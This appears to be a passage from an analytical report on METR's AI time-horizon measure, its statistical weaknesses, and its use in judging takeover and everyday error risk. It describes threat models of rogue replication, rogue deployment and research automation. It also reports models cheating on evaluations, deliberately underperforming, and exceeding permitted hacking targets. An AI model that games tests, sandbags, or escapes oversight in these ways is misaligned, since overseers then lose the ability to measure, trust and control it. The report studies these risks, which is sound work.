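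The trend is therefore fairly reliable, but the hour estimates for individual models are not. Most of these errors would not overturn the claim that the best models' horizons have grown severalfold in a year, but they often leave it uncertain whether a particular model has passed eight hours. That would be a problem for any rule that used a number of hours as its threshold.

### Whether human time tracks difficulty for an AI

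Even perfectly accurate human times might not show how hard a task is for a machine. METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for an AI by the same amount, whether from one minute to two or from ten hours to twenty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), two statisticians at Berkeley, tested this assumption in October. Their paper, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AIs.

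They replaced the straight line in METR's formula with a flexible curve, which is the same for every AI. The curve can bend anywhere but can never fall as human time rises. The fitted curve is close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat from about 2 to 30 minutes, so a task that takes a person half an hour is hardly more difficult for an AI than one that takes a few minutes.

A model whose horizon grows from 3 minutes to 30 minutes has improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours. METR's chart shows the two improvements as equal because both are tenfold increases.

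To check that the bend wasn't an accident of the data, Nguyen and Fithian divided the task families into five groups, fitted their models to four of them and predicted results on the fifth, repeating this for each group. They compared the predictions with those of a version of METR's formula that gives every AI the same slope, which was more accurate than METR's usual formula. Their curve had better average scores on all 12 measures of accuracy. Much of the gain came from AIs with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, such as GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The best current models have horizons well above that range.

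The flat stretch mostly no longer matters for frontier models, but it may still matter for laws that exempt simple tasks. Checking a form for missing fields or converting a file by hand often takes a person between two minutes and half an hour. If the result carried over to office work, human time would be almost useless for ranking such tasks by how hard they are for an AI. It may not carry over, because METR's tasks are mainly software tasks. Nguyen and Fithian also see no reason why the relationship should stay straight for tasks much longer than those in the suite, so another flat or steep stretch could appear among tasks that take weeks.

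Human time also leaves much of an AI's success or failure on individual tasks unexplained. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across the data. When an AI attempted a task several times, all its attempts had the same result in 83% of cases. That figure should have been about 60% if the chance of success depended only on the AI and the task's human time, so something else about the tasks must matter a good deal. A "50% horizon" therefore describes a mixture of tasks that a model can do and tasks that it can't, more than a 50% chance of success on each.

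### Other kinds of work

In follow-up work, METR applied its method outside software. Horizons for mathematics were fairly similar to those for software, but horizons for visual computer use, such as operating a program by looking at the screen and clicking, were 40 to 100 times shorter. METR's discussion of limits attributes this partly to the models' poor perception. It also puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

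These results fit the earlier point that seeing takes people almost no mental effort. A person finds the right button in a second, so the step adds almost nothing to a task's length in human time, even when it is the hardest part for the machine. The horizon still has some meaning for such tasks, but an hour of clicking through menus and an hour of programming differ greatly in difficulty for an AI.

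For some tasks, human time barely works as a measure of how hard they are for AIs. When METR applied its method to questions about videos, it found little correlation between how long people took and how often AIs succeeded. Nguyen and Fithian also cite a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues in which human time was a poor predictor of AI success across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. This is a more serious problem than a short horizon, because the concept of a horizon depends on success falling as tasks get longer.

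SWE-Lancer, a benchmark that OpenAI built from freelance programming jobs, is a more surprising exception because its tasks are software tasks. OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and how often a model succeeded at it, although one would expect expensive jobs to take longer. The METR author says he still doesn't know why. But price is only a proxy for time, since a client may pay more because a bug is urgent or because the first offer attracted nobody. The result is therefore less direct evidence against human time than the video study is.

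METR's tasks are also tidier than most paid work. They come with complete instructions and clear criteria for success, and they require no knowledge of a particular company or its code. METR therefore compares a two-hour task to what a new hire, rather than an experienced employee, could do in two hours. In METR's first study, AI agents did worse on messier tasks. METR later found that agents' results dropped substantially when it judged their work as a whole rather than by automatic checks alone.

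In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that the gap with real work is enormous, using data that OpenAI and Google published about tasks inside their own companies. According to Faisal, Naam puts the time horizon on these tasks, at an 80% success rate, at about 16 minutes for OpenAI (after an adjustment) and nine minutes for Google. The figures he extrapolated from METR's chart for the same models are 33 and 41 times higher.

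Naam derived the higher figures from another index of AI ability, not from METR measurements. The 80% horizons are also sensitive to the slope of the curve, and METR found that reasonable alternative curves could double them. Employees may also ask for things nobody could do, an objection Naam discusses in an addendum. None of this seems likely to explain a factor of 30 or more, and OpenAI reported that its models do worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original suite. An estimate of an AI's error rate at work based on its time horizon will probably be too low.

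### Difficulty from the models' own results

One alternative drops human time and works out difficulty from the AIs' successes and failures. The statistical method is item response theory, which test designers use to estimate how hard exam questions are and how able the students are, both from the same set of answers. In its simplest form, known as the Rasch model, the probability that an AI succeeds at a task is:

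p = σ(α − βθ)

Here α is the AI's ability, θ is the task's difficulty, and β is a scaling constant that all the AIs share. A computer estimates α and θ by finding the set of abilities and difficulties that best fits the whole table of passes and fails.

Suppose two tasks each take a person ten minutes. All five AIs tested pass the first, but only the AI with the best results on other tasks passes the second. Under item response theory, the second task would be rated much harder, whereas METR's formula would give both the same difficulty. If only the weakest AI had passed the second task, item response theory would work poorly, because a single ability score for each AI can't explain that result.

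Nguyen and Fithian's more elaborate model combines the two approaches. It treats a task's difficulty as the sum of a part that depends on human time, a part shared by all tasks in its family, and a part specific to that task. This let them plot the AI difficulty of each of the 228 tasks against its human time and see the flat stretch.

When they plotted the AIs' ability scores instead of their horizons, and rescaled the scores to fit METR's chart, the result was almost identical to that chart. It matched more closely than their own corrected horizons did. METR's chart may therefore be a better picture of the AIs' ability than of the length of task they can do. If so, its trend would still reflect changes in ability even if the hours on its axis were wrong.

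Evaluators can also use many more tests if they don't need to know how long each task takes a human. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, uses a form of item response theory to combine many benchmarks, including ones on which nobody timed a person. This avoids the expense of hiring professionals and the errors in their times.

The most obvious loss is the unit, because a legislator can understand "eight hours" but not a difficulty of 1.3. The scale's zero point and unit size are arbitrary and have to be set by convention, as with Fahrenheit and Celsius. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) also argues that no existing measure of AI capability has units of equal size, in the way that one degree Celsius is always the same increase in temperature. In the Rasch model, each extra point of ability multiplies the odds of success by the same factor on every task, but this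 doesn't establish that each point is an equal improvement in capability.

A single score can also hide differences between kinds of work. Lee broke the Epoch index down by subject in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. GPT-6 Astra led overall at the time, with 166 points to 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, but Fable 5.1 led in software engineering, with 167 to Astra's 164. A time horizon has the same weakness, but METR at least names the kind of task its hours refer to.

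Estimating difficulty this way requires AI results on the task, which is the main drawback for someone who wants a proxy before a system is in use. A company can ask an experienced clerk how long a new task takes and get an answer the same day. To place that task on the difficulty scale, it would have to run several AIs on it and have a reliable way to mark their answers. Nguyen and Fithian's curve partly avoids this by converting a task's human time into an expected difficulty with a margin of error. But they fitted the curve to METR's software tasks, so using it for benefit claims or job applications would require new data.

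## Using task length to judge catastrophic risk

In November 2025, METR had just tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model for programming. It used a time horizon to argue that the models OpenAI was likely to build over the next six months carried very little risk of an AI takeover. METR published each step of the argument, so readers can see unusually easily how it infers risk from task length and what else it has to assume.

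### From under three hours to low risk

METR looked at two developments that it thinks would probably come before a takeover:

- AI research automation. AI systems make AI researchers more than ten times as fast, or set off an equally dangerous burst of progress in some other way.
- Rogue replication. AI systems acquire and keep the resources they need to run without humans, and evade attempts to shut them down.

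METR reasoned that the risk of a takeover is probably low if AI systems can do neither, though it acknowledged that there may be other routes. Either development could begin inside a company before it releases a model, so METR had to estimate both what the current model could do and what OpenAI might build next.

METR started with the new model's 50% horizon, which it measured at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. This was a modest improvement, in line with the trend, over GPT-5, which had scored 2 hours 17 minutes on the suite METR used at the time. The new model's 80% horizon was only about half an hour. METR also tried two programming projects that should each take a skilled person more than 20 hours. The model and an early version of it made ten attempts in total, and all of them failed.

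METR then projected the horizon forward. It resampled its data many times to get a range of plausible starting points and growth rates. It also started the growth 60 days before the release, in case OpenAI already had an equally capable model in private use by then. For each future date it took the 97.5th percentile, which only one projection in 40 exceeds. This gave a worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, about five times the measured horizon. For comparison, seven months of growth at the faster of METR's two historical rates, a doubling every four months, would give about nine hours. METR thought most other projection methods would give less than 20 hours, and adopted 20 hours as its ceiling.

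The last step was to argue that a model with a 20-hour horizon still couldn't do either of the two dangerous things. It would fail more than half the time at tasks that take a person longer than 20 hours. Its 80% horizon would probably be about five hours, so it would also often fail at a day's work.

METR's main argument about research automation was that the need to check an AI's work limits how much it can speed people up. Suppose a piece of code takes an engineer ten hours to write, and reading and correcting an AI's version takes an hour and a half. Even if the AI writes it instantly, the engineer becomes at most 6.7 times as fast. A tenfold gain requires people to spend less than a tenth of the original time on supervision, and METR didn't expect anyone to trust such unreliable models with so little supervision. METR also argued that rogue replication would require a model to carry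 out much more complex operations while police and fraud teams were trying to stop it.

METR's argument only required the danger from either threat to start at a horizon somewhere above 20 hours. METR based this premise on judgement and experience with earlier systems, and didn't name a horizon at which either threat would become realistic.

### What else had to be true

Several of the argument's assumptions have nothing to do with how long a task takes:

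- The trend continues. METR said it couldn't rule out a sudden jump from an algorithmic breakthrough or an especially large increase in computing power.
- The model wasn't underperforming on purpose. OpenAI told METR that it hadn't suppressed the relevant abilities or directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning. METR found no sign of deliberate underperformance in 81 transcripts, but it described its evidence as weak.
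- METR saw the model at its best. OpenAI said it had shared every technique and internal tool known to improve performance drastically.
- The model had few easy opportunities for sabotage. OpenAI said that it didn't rely on the model for critical safety work and that people oversaw any security-critical functions. (Access and permissions may be a better proxy for risk in their own right.)
- Tests overstate what models can do in practice. METR had seen agents solve hard, hour-long coding tasks and still make catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine. It therefore treated benchmark results as a rough upper limit on real ability.

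METR didn't verify OpenAI's statements. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the text, although METR says it changed no conclusions as a result. If OpenAI had given the same model unsupervised control of its security systems, the model's time horizon would still have been 2 hours 42 minutes, but the risk would have been much higher.

The last assumption still looks sound for ordinary office work. In November 2026 Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own staff's work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met Epoch's standard for an employee, even though the six included the top two models on Epoch's capabilities index. Naam's comparison of benchmark horizons with work inside OpenAI and Google also supports this assumption.

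### When the tests ran out

Within months, a test of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview cast doubt on the argument. METR tested an early version in March 2026 and estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. This estimate exceeds the worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes for the following month.

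The forecast didn't clearly fail, since it covered only OpenAI's models, METR had changed its task suite in January, and the interval for Mythos Preview includes the forecast figure. A more serious problem is that METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable on that suite, so it couldn't have told whether a model had passed the 20-hour ceiling. A calculation in November had already hinted at this problem. To see how high its tests could go, METR had calculated the horizon of an imaginary agent that matched the best model on every task. The result was about 10 hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes without some possibly faulty tasks. The ceiling was above what the tests could measure from the start, though this mattered little while models were far below it.

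By June, METR could no longer put an upper limit on what the best models could do. When it tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, the model solved some that no public model had solved before. METR (2026) concluded that it would need harder tasks to find the limit. It still thought Mythos 5 probably couldn't "fully and reliably automate R&D for frontier projects spanning multiple weeks". It based this judgment on the general trend, a little information from Anthropic and some poor decisions the model had made in an open-ended research task.

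METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's newest model, failed in a different way, because the result depended almost entirely on how METR scored the model's cheating. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup.

| Treatment of cheating | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 2 hours 42 minutes | 11.3 hours (95% interval 5 to 40) |
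| Discard the attempts | not reported | 71 hours (13 to 11,400) |
| Count it as success | about 3 hours 50 minutes | over 270 hours |

The choice had changed the earlier model's horizon by about 40%, but it changed GPT-5.6 Sol's more than twentyfold. Discarding the attempts also left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. The lowest of the three figures is below the 20-hour ceiling, and the highest is more than 13 times that ceiling. METR did not consider any of them a robust measurement.

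METR nevertheless concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol wouldn't make fully automated AI research possible, based on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The trend is reasonable evidence of what an average new model will be like, but it can't reveal a model that breaks the trend, a possibility METR had said in November that it couldn't rule out. Only the benchmark scores could have revealed such a break, and OpenAI had supplied those scores for its own model.

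The cheating is also evidence about risk that a time horizon doesn't capture. OpenAI estimated that in about one in 400 coding tasks taken from its employees, GPT-5.6 Sol did something a reasonable user probably wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. METR found some reassurance in how openly the model misbehaved, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR said it might worry more about a later model that seemed better behaved, since it could have learned to avoid detection.

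### Looking at the threat itself

METR's later assessments of Anthropic's models have relied less on its own tests. METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 mainly using information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff. In November, METR (2026) described Mythos 5.2 as a substantial step forward on tasks with checkable answers, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

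By then the best models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, roughly twice the old ceiling. Passing 20 hours had removed METR's reason for confidence, but the danger METR had in mind had not appeared. This is how such a ceiling should work, since a horizon below it is some evidence that a threat is out of reach, and exceeding it only removes that evidence. Anyone who treated 20 hours as the point where catastrophe becomes likely would have raised a needless alarm.

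METR has also tried to measure the acceleration of AI research directly, using inside access to Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's finding that AI capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's own contribution to research probably accounts for most of the increase. The figure isn't directly comparable with METR's tenfold threshold, which concerned the speed of researchers and not the overall pace of progress, but it measures the threat much more directly than a time horizon does.

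Outsiders can't check an assessment that relies on a developer's confidential evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that even METR and Anthropic's researchers were very unsure how to interpret much of it. A time horizon is a cruder measure, but METR can calculate one for any public model without confidential information from the developer.

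The result at Anthropic is also hard to reconcile with the idea that AI must handle very long tasks before it speeds up research much. Naam's figures for the length of tasks that AI could do reliably inside OpenAI and Google were only minutes. Anthropic may be ahead of both companies, an objection Naam discusses. Or researchers may gain a lot by giving AI many short tasks and combining the results themselves. If so, the length of the longest task a model can finish alone is a poor guide to this threat until people are barely involved in the research.

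The other threat METR considers has changed too. Between mid-February and mid-March 2026, METR studied the AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. It concluded that these agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", which METR's progress report for March to June 2026 describes as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge. Starting one is probably easier than rogue replication, because an agent that already runs on a company's computers doesn't have to find its own. A 20-hour ceiling for rogue replication therefore offers little reassurance about rogue deployments.

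### Hours in developers' safety frameworks

AI developers publish frameworks that state which model abilities would require stronger safeguards. The thresholds in these frameworks mostly describe what a model could cause, and rarely refer to task length in hours.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels, High and Critical, for each of three areas. In the 2025 version, a model reaches High in AI self-improvement if it helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would. Critical means fully automated AI research. One sign of it would be producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that the same progress took in 2024. Although this sign is a length of time, it measures the progress of a whole company rather than the difficulty of a task.

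A model's risk rating can differ sharply between areas. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), which reports on the model's safety testing, treats all three models in the GPT-5.6 family, including Luna, the cheapest and fastest, as High in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk. It treats none of them as High in self-improvement. A single time horizon for each model couldn't express this pattern.

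Anthropic once used task length to decide when a model needed more testing. Its October 2024 policy set a checkpoint for models that could do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. Reaching the checkpoint didn't automatically require stricter safeguards, which limited the consequences of a false alarm. More recently, according to Naam, Anthropic has said that it will soon reach a threshold at which AI doubles its pace of progress. Anthropic's risk report on Claude Mythos Preview instead examines possible routes to harm, such as a model that poisons the training data of later models or copies itself out of the company.

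Even so, evaluators still use task length, because they have to decide whether a model is as useful as a mid-career engineer and the available tests largely measure performance on tasks. METR's verdict on Mythos 5 referred to projects of several weeks because a fully automated researcher would have to do that kind of work. Task length is now mostly one piece of evidence among several, and the threshold itself is defined by something closer to the harm.

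### Harm from short tasks

METR said in November 2025 that its argument didn't cover misuse, persuasion, the effects of widespread use, or help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It also didn't assess whether the model was aligned, and it mostly set aside sabotage of an AI company by the company's own models, partly because METR had trouble deciding what should count.

Many of these harms don't require the AI to work alone for long. A model could in principle sabotage a security system with a few lines of code, although hiding the change from reviewers might take much more skill. A person who misuses an AI supplies the goal and the plan, and may need the AI for only one step.

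AI is already very strong at some short tasks, such as persuasion. Arguing a case or asking for a donation usually takes a person minutes, and chatbots have matched or beaten human persuaders in experiments. These experiments don't measure how much damage the ability might do, but a fraudster or a political campaign could use it, and one system can hold a very large number of conversations at once.

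In early 2026, people used the image editing in Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to turn ordinary photographs of real people, mostly women but also some children, into sexualised pictures without their consent. Each picture took one short request. Someone skilled with editing software could already have made such a picture, probably in about an hour, so the task is short by METR's measure too. Grok let people without that skill make these pictures inside a social network, where they could publish them immediately. In the formula for expected harm, the number of uses and the severity were high, but the error rate hardly mattered because the harm came from edits that worked.

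Neither case is a catastrophe of the kind METR was assessing, so neither shows that its argument was wrong. But both show the problem with reading its conclusion as a general claim that models with short horizons are safe. A regulator who exempted every system with a horizon under an hour would exempt image editors and persuasive chatbots as well as spell-checkers.

### Harm that takes long, reliable work

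METR's inference is much more convincing for the two threats it was designed for. To survive on its own, an AI would have to get money, rent computers, copy itself, keep everything running and avoid notice, possibly for months. A failure at almost any point could end the attempt.

If a plan has n steps, each step succeeds with probability p, and one failure ruins the plan, the chance of success is pⁿ. With 20 steps, a system that gets each one right 90% of the time completes the plan only 12% of the time. At 99% per step, it succeeds 82% of the time. A small improvement in reliability on each step can therefore turn a plan that is unlikely to succeed into a likely one, which is a reason to expect that warning time could be short.

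The formula assumes that a failed step can't be repaired and a failed plan can't be retried, but neither is always true. With 20 independent attempts, the system with a 12% chance of success would have a better than 90% chance of succeeding at least once. Retries would help less than this figure suggests, because an AI that fails at a task once tends to fail at it again, so real attempts are less independent.

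How much repeated attempts help depends on the threat. A failed attempt at rogue replication may alert the company, which can then shut the system down. In research, a failed experiment uses up only computing time, and a program can often pick out the attempt that worked. A 50% horizon is therefore a fairly cautious measure for rogue replication, where a 50% chance of success at each stage would be far too low. It is less cautious for research automation, where a model might make useful progress on tasks it usually fails.

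OpenAI applies similar reasoning to misuse. It writes in the GPT-5.6 system card that "severe harm requires a chain of successful steps", and it places safeguards along the whole chain so that an attacker who gets past one still faces the others. This supports the view that the worst cyberattacks and biological attacks are long and difficult projects. But the AI's part in a long project can be short. If a capable group can do 19 of the 20 steps and needs a model for the remaining one, the model's time horizon only has to cover that step.

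## Whether harder tasks produce more or worse AI errors

Most AI systems that laws have to classify could never seize power, and the main worry about them is ordinary mistakes. Using task complexity as a proxy for their risk therefore assumes that harder tasks produce more mistakes, or more damaging ones. Safety engineers quantified the link between task and error long before modern AI, but only for errors made by people.

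### Error rates for people

Human reliability analysis estimates how likely a worker is to make a mistake at a given task. Engineers developed it mainly for nuclear plants and other dangerous sites. One of the quickest methods is HEART, the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique, which J. C. Williams introduced in the 1980s. The analyst decides which of a short list of generic tasks the job most resembles, and each of these has a basic error probability. Seven of them, slightly shortened, are:

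| Generic task in HEART | Basic error probability | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Totally unfamiliar task, done at speed with no real idea of the consequences | 55% | 35–97% |
| Changing a system's state in one attempt, without supervision or procedures | 26% | 14–42% |
| Complex task that needs a high level of understanding and skill | 16% | 12–28% |
| Fairly simple task, done fast or with scant attention | 9% | 6–13% |
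| Routine, highly practised, rapid task that needs little skill | 2% | 0.7–4.5% |
| Changing a system's state by following procedures, with some checking | 0.3% | 0.08–0.7% |
| Completely familiar routine task, done by a motivated expert with time to correct mistakes | 0.04% | 0.008–0.9% |

The analyst then adjusts the figure for conditions that make errors more likely:

error probability = basic probability × [(M₁ − 1) × A₁ + 1] × [(M₂ − 1) × A₂ + 1] × …

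M is the most that a condition can multiply the error rate by, and A is the analyst's judgement, from 0 to 1, of how much of that effect applies. A shortage of time for catching mistakes has an M of 11, and a lack of independent checking has an M of 3. Suppose a clerk does a routine task under both conditions, with an A of 0.4 for the time shortage and 0.5 for the lack of checking. The multipliers are then 5 and 2, which raise the error probability from 2% to 20%, higher than the basic figure for a complex task.

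In HEART, a complex task has eight times the basic error rate of a routine one. But the task descriptions combine complexity with other factors. Changing a system's state is nearly 90 times as error-prone without procedures or supervision as with procedures and some checking, although the operation may be identical. A fairly simple task done carelessly is more than half as error-prone as a complex one.

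SPAR-H, which Idaho National Laboratory wrote for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2005), scores complexity separately from seven other factors that affect the probability of error. It starts from an error probability of 1% for a diagnosis (working out what is going on) and 0.1% for an action, which the analyst multiplies by a number for each factor. High complexity multiplies the probability by five and moderate complexity by two, while an obvious diagnosis divides it by ten. Missing procedures multiply it by 50, as do missing or misleading instruments. An obvious diagnosis with no written procedure therefore has an error probability of 5%, the same as a highly complex diagnosis with adequate procedures.

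These figures are rough. In the 1990s Barry Kirwan took estimates that practitioners had made with HEART and two similar methods and compared them with known error rates. About 72% of the estimates were within a factor of ten. The methods also give only the probability of an error. To find out how bad the error would be, nuclear analysts put that probability into a separate model of the plant, which traces what happens after, for example, an operator leaves a valve shut.

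Routine work can account for most errors even when its error rate is much lower, because people do so much more of it. An office that handles 100 complex cases a year at HEART's 16% error rate would make 16 mistakes. If it also makes 50,000 routine entries at a 2% error rate, it would make 1,000 mistakes in those. A regulator who looked only at the complex cases would miss over 98% of the office's errors.

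### The failure rate for a one-minute task

METR's logistic curve, which relates an AI's chance of success to human completion time, allows a similar estimate for AI. Two points on the curve are enough to calculate the rest of it. In November 2025, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a 50% horizon of 162 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 30 minutes. The slope and the failure rate for a one-minute task follow:

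β = ln 4 / ln(162/30) ≈ 0.82

failure rate = 1 / (1 + 162^0.82) ≈ 1.5%

At that rate, a million one-minute tasks would produce about 15,000 failures. This failure rate of about 1.5% is close to HEART's 2% for a person doing routine work, and more than seven times the error rate of the invented signature checker.

On the same curve, the model would fail at 44% of two-hour tasks. Harder tasks therefore fail far more often, but easier tasks can produce more failures for the same amount of work. Two hours of human work could be one two-hour task, with 0.44 expected failures, or 120 one-minute tasks, with 1.8, about four times as many. Each failure on a short task wastes much less work, so someone would have to redo about 53 minutes of work on average in the first case and under two minutes in the second. But redoing work only burdens the user, and failures can also harm other people. Wrongly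 marking a benefit claim as incomplete in a one-minute task could do more harm than failing at an afternoon of programming.

Newer figures make the calculation look less reliable:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Slope | Implied failure rate at one minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 137 minutes | 25 minutes | 0.81 | 1.8% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | 162 minutes | 30 minutes | 0.82 | 1.5% |
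| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 870 minutes | 63 minutes | 0.53 | 2.7% |

METR estimated the horizons, and tdo (2025) quotes the 50% and 80% figures for GPT-5 in *tdko's Shortform*. The Opus 4.6 figures predate METR's March correction. Replacing that model's 50% horizon with the later estimate of about 12 hours, while keeping its 80% horizon, gives 2.3%.

Opus 4.6 can do much longer tasks than the other two models, so its higher implied failure rate on one-minute tasks probably comes from the shape of the fitted curve, not from more actual failures. METR warns that its formula has only two parameters and so doesn't fit the top and bottom of the curve separately. If a model gets better at very long tasks that it usually fails, the fitted slope flattens, which can lower its 80% horizon even if the model does no worse on shorter tasks. The same flattening raises the implied failure rate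 at one minute.

Faulty tasks add to the problem, because a perfect model would appear to fail 1.5% of the time if 1.5% of the short tasks in a suite were broken. Under METR's formula, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max would fail 2.6% of two-minute tasks and 20% of half-hour tasks, but these rates would be much closer together if the curve were nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, as Nguyen and Fithian found.

The 1.5% figure is therefore a rough indication that a 2025 model might fail on the order of 1% of the time on very short software tasks. It is not a measured error rate for any office task. It is also a poor guide to how often a system will fail when it repeats one task, since an AI's attempts at the same task usually all succeed or all fail. A million runs of one kind of check might produce almost no failures, or failures in nearly every case of a certain type, such as forms with a double-barrelled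 surname.

### Length compared with kind of work

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's coding agents complete its internal research tasks without human help. In October, the agents completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Longer tasks failed more often, but doubling the length lowered the success rate by only 11 percentage points.

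The kind of work made a much larger difference than task length. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. Length may explain some of this gap, if monitoring tasks tend to be shorter, but the gap between the two length bands is only a fifth as large.

The choice of model also mattered more than task length. In March, the agents completed only 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks and 13% of four-to-eight-hour tasks. By October, they completed a larger share of the four-to-eight-hour tasks than they had of the two-to-four-hour tasks in March. An error rate assigned to a task in March would therefore have been badly out of date by October.

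### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Two systems with the same error rate can fail in very different ways. One might reject every applicant with a foreign degree, while the other rejects the same number of applicants more or less at random. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied how this difference changes as tasks get harder. They split a model's error into two parts:

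error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance is how much its answers differ from one run to the next. The main measure in the study is error-incoherence:

error-incoherence = total variance / total error, with both totals taken over all the questions

An error-incoherence of 0 means that the model makes the same mistakes every time, and a value of 1 means that all its error comes from inconsistency. Suppose the correct answer to a question is 100. A model that always answers 110 has a squared error of 100, all of it bias. A model that answers 90 half the time and 110 the other half has the same squared error, but all of it is variance because its average answer is correct. A model that alternates between 100 and 120 has an error-incoherence of 0.5.

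For multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues asked models for the probability that each option was correct and used a version of this split designed for probabilities. For programming tasks, they recorded which automatic tests each attempt passed and compared that with passing all of them.

Researchers ran Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open-weight Qwen3 models, generally at least 30 times per question. The questions came from GPQA, a science test; MMLU, a general knowledge test; SWE-bench, a set of real programming problems; and a set of questions about AI safety. The researchers sorted the questions into equal groups by how long a model reasoned or how many actions it took. In every setting, the groups with longer reasoning had higher error-incoherence.

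Models tend to reason longer about harder questions, so this result could be due to difficulty alone. To test that, the team compared, for each question, runs in which a model reasoned for longer than its median with runs in which it reasoned for less. The longer runs were substantially more incoherent, although accuracy was similar. Long reasoning is therefore associated with inconsistent errors even when the task stays the same. This doesn't prove that the length causes the inconsistency, since a run may become long because it has already gone wrong.

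Deliberately giving the models a larger reasoning budget, by contrast, improved accuracy and slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. Hägele and colleagues suggest that a larger budget gives a model more chances to backtrack and correct its errors.

Larger models were not consistently more coherent. Within the Qwen3 family, tested at sizes up to 32 billion parameters, larger models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. Their remaining errors were more consistent than those of smaller models on easy questions but less consistent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. The team found something similar when it trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Making these models bigger reduced bias much faster than variance.

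### Which kind of error is worse

Inconsistent errors are easier to find and reduce than consistent ones. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several answers from o4-mini, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, while the bias stayed the same. An office could run a system several times on each task and have a person review any case where the answers differ. This would catch many of the errors on a hard task, but not those the system makes every time.

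Easy tasks may still be risky if a capable model's remaining errors on them are mostly consistent. Repeating the task won't reveal these errors, and they will tend to affect the same people. A parser that always misreads one date format will do so for everyone who uses that format. Random errors may affect as many people, but they are less likely to exclude a whole group.

Error-incoherence, however, is only the share of error that comes from variance, so easy tasks need not have more consistent error in total. For example, a model might have a total error of 2 on easy questions, 20% of it variance, and 40 on hard questions, 80% of it variance. Its consistent error, or bias, would then be 1.6 on the easy questions and 8 on the hard ones, which is five times as much.

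Inconsistent errors can also be very damaging when an AI takes actions, because averaging several attempts doesn't help after one has deleted a database. Hägele and colleagues expect failures on complex tasks to look more like industrial accidents than steady pursuit of a wrong goal. This prediction is about the form of the failures, not their severity, since an industrial accident may kill many people.

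Hägele and colleagues didn't measure the severity of errors. Their paper starts from the premise that failures become more severe as tasks grow in scope, but none of the experiments test it. Most of the tasks have a clear correct answer, because bias can't be defined without one, and all the frontier models date from 2025. The researchers also assume that the models' training rewarded roughly the right thing. Where it didn't, they worry that consistent errors would come to dominate as models improve.

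### The same task with different models

Task complexity can't explain differences between models on the same task, some of which are very large. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, had a higher rate of detected cheating than any other public model that METR (2026) had tested with the same set-up.

OpenAI's model announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible hacking task will go beyond the target it has permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards that OpenAI adds in its products, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Astra is also the better hacker, so this kind of misbehaviour does not seem to simply rise with capability.

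A third comparison includes a safeguard. OpenAI chose computer-use tasks that were likely to provoke misbehaviour and recorded how often each model caused a bad outcome:

| Model | Without automatic review | With automatic review |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.4% | 1.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.5% | not reported |
| Claude Opus 5 | 11.5% | not reported |
| Claude Fable 5 | 18.3% | not reported |
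| GPT-5.6 Sol | 22.0% | 4.3% |

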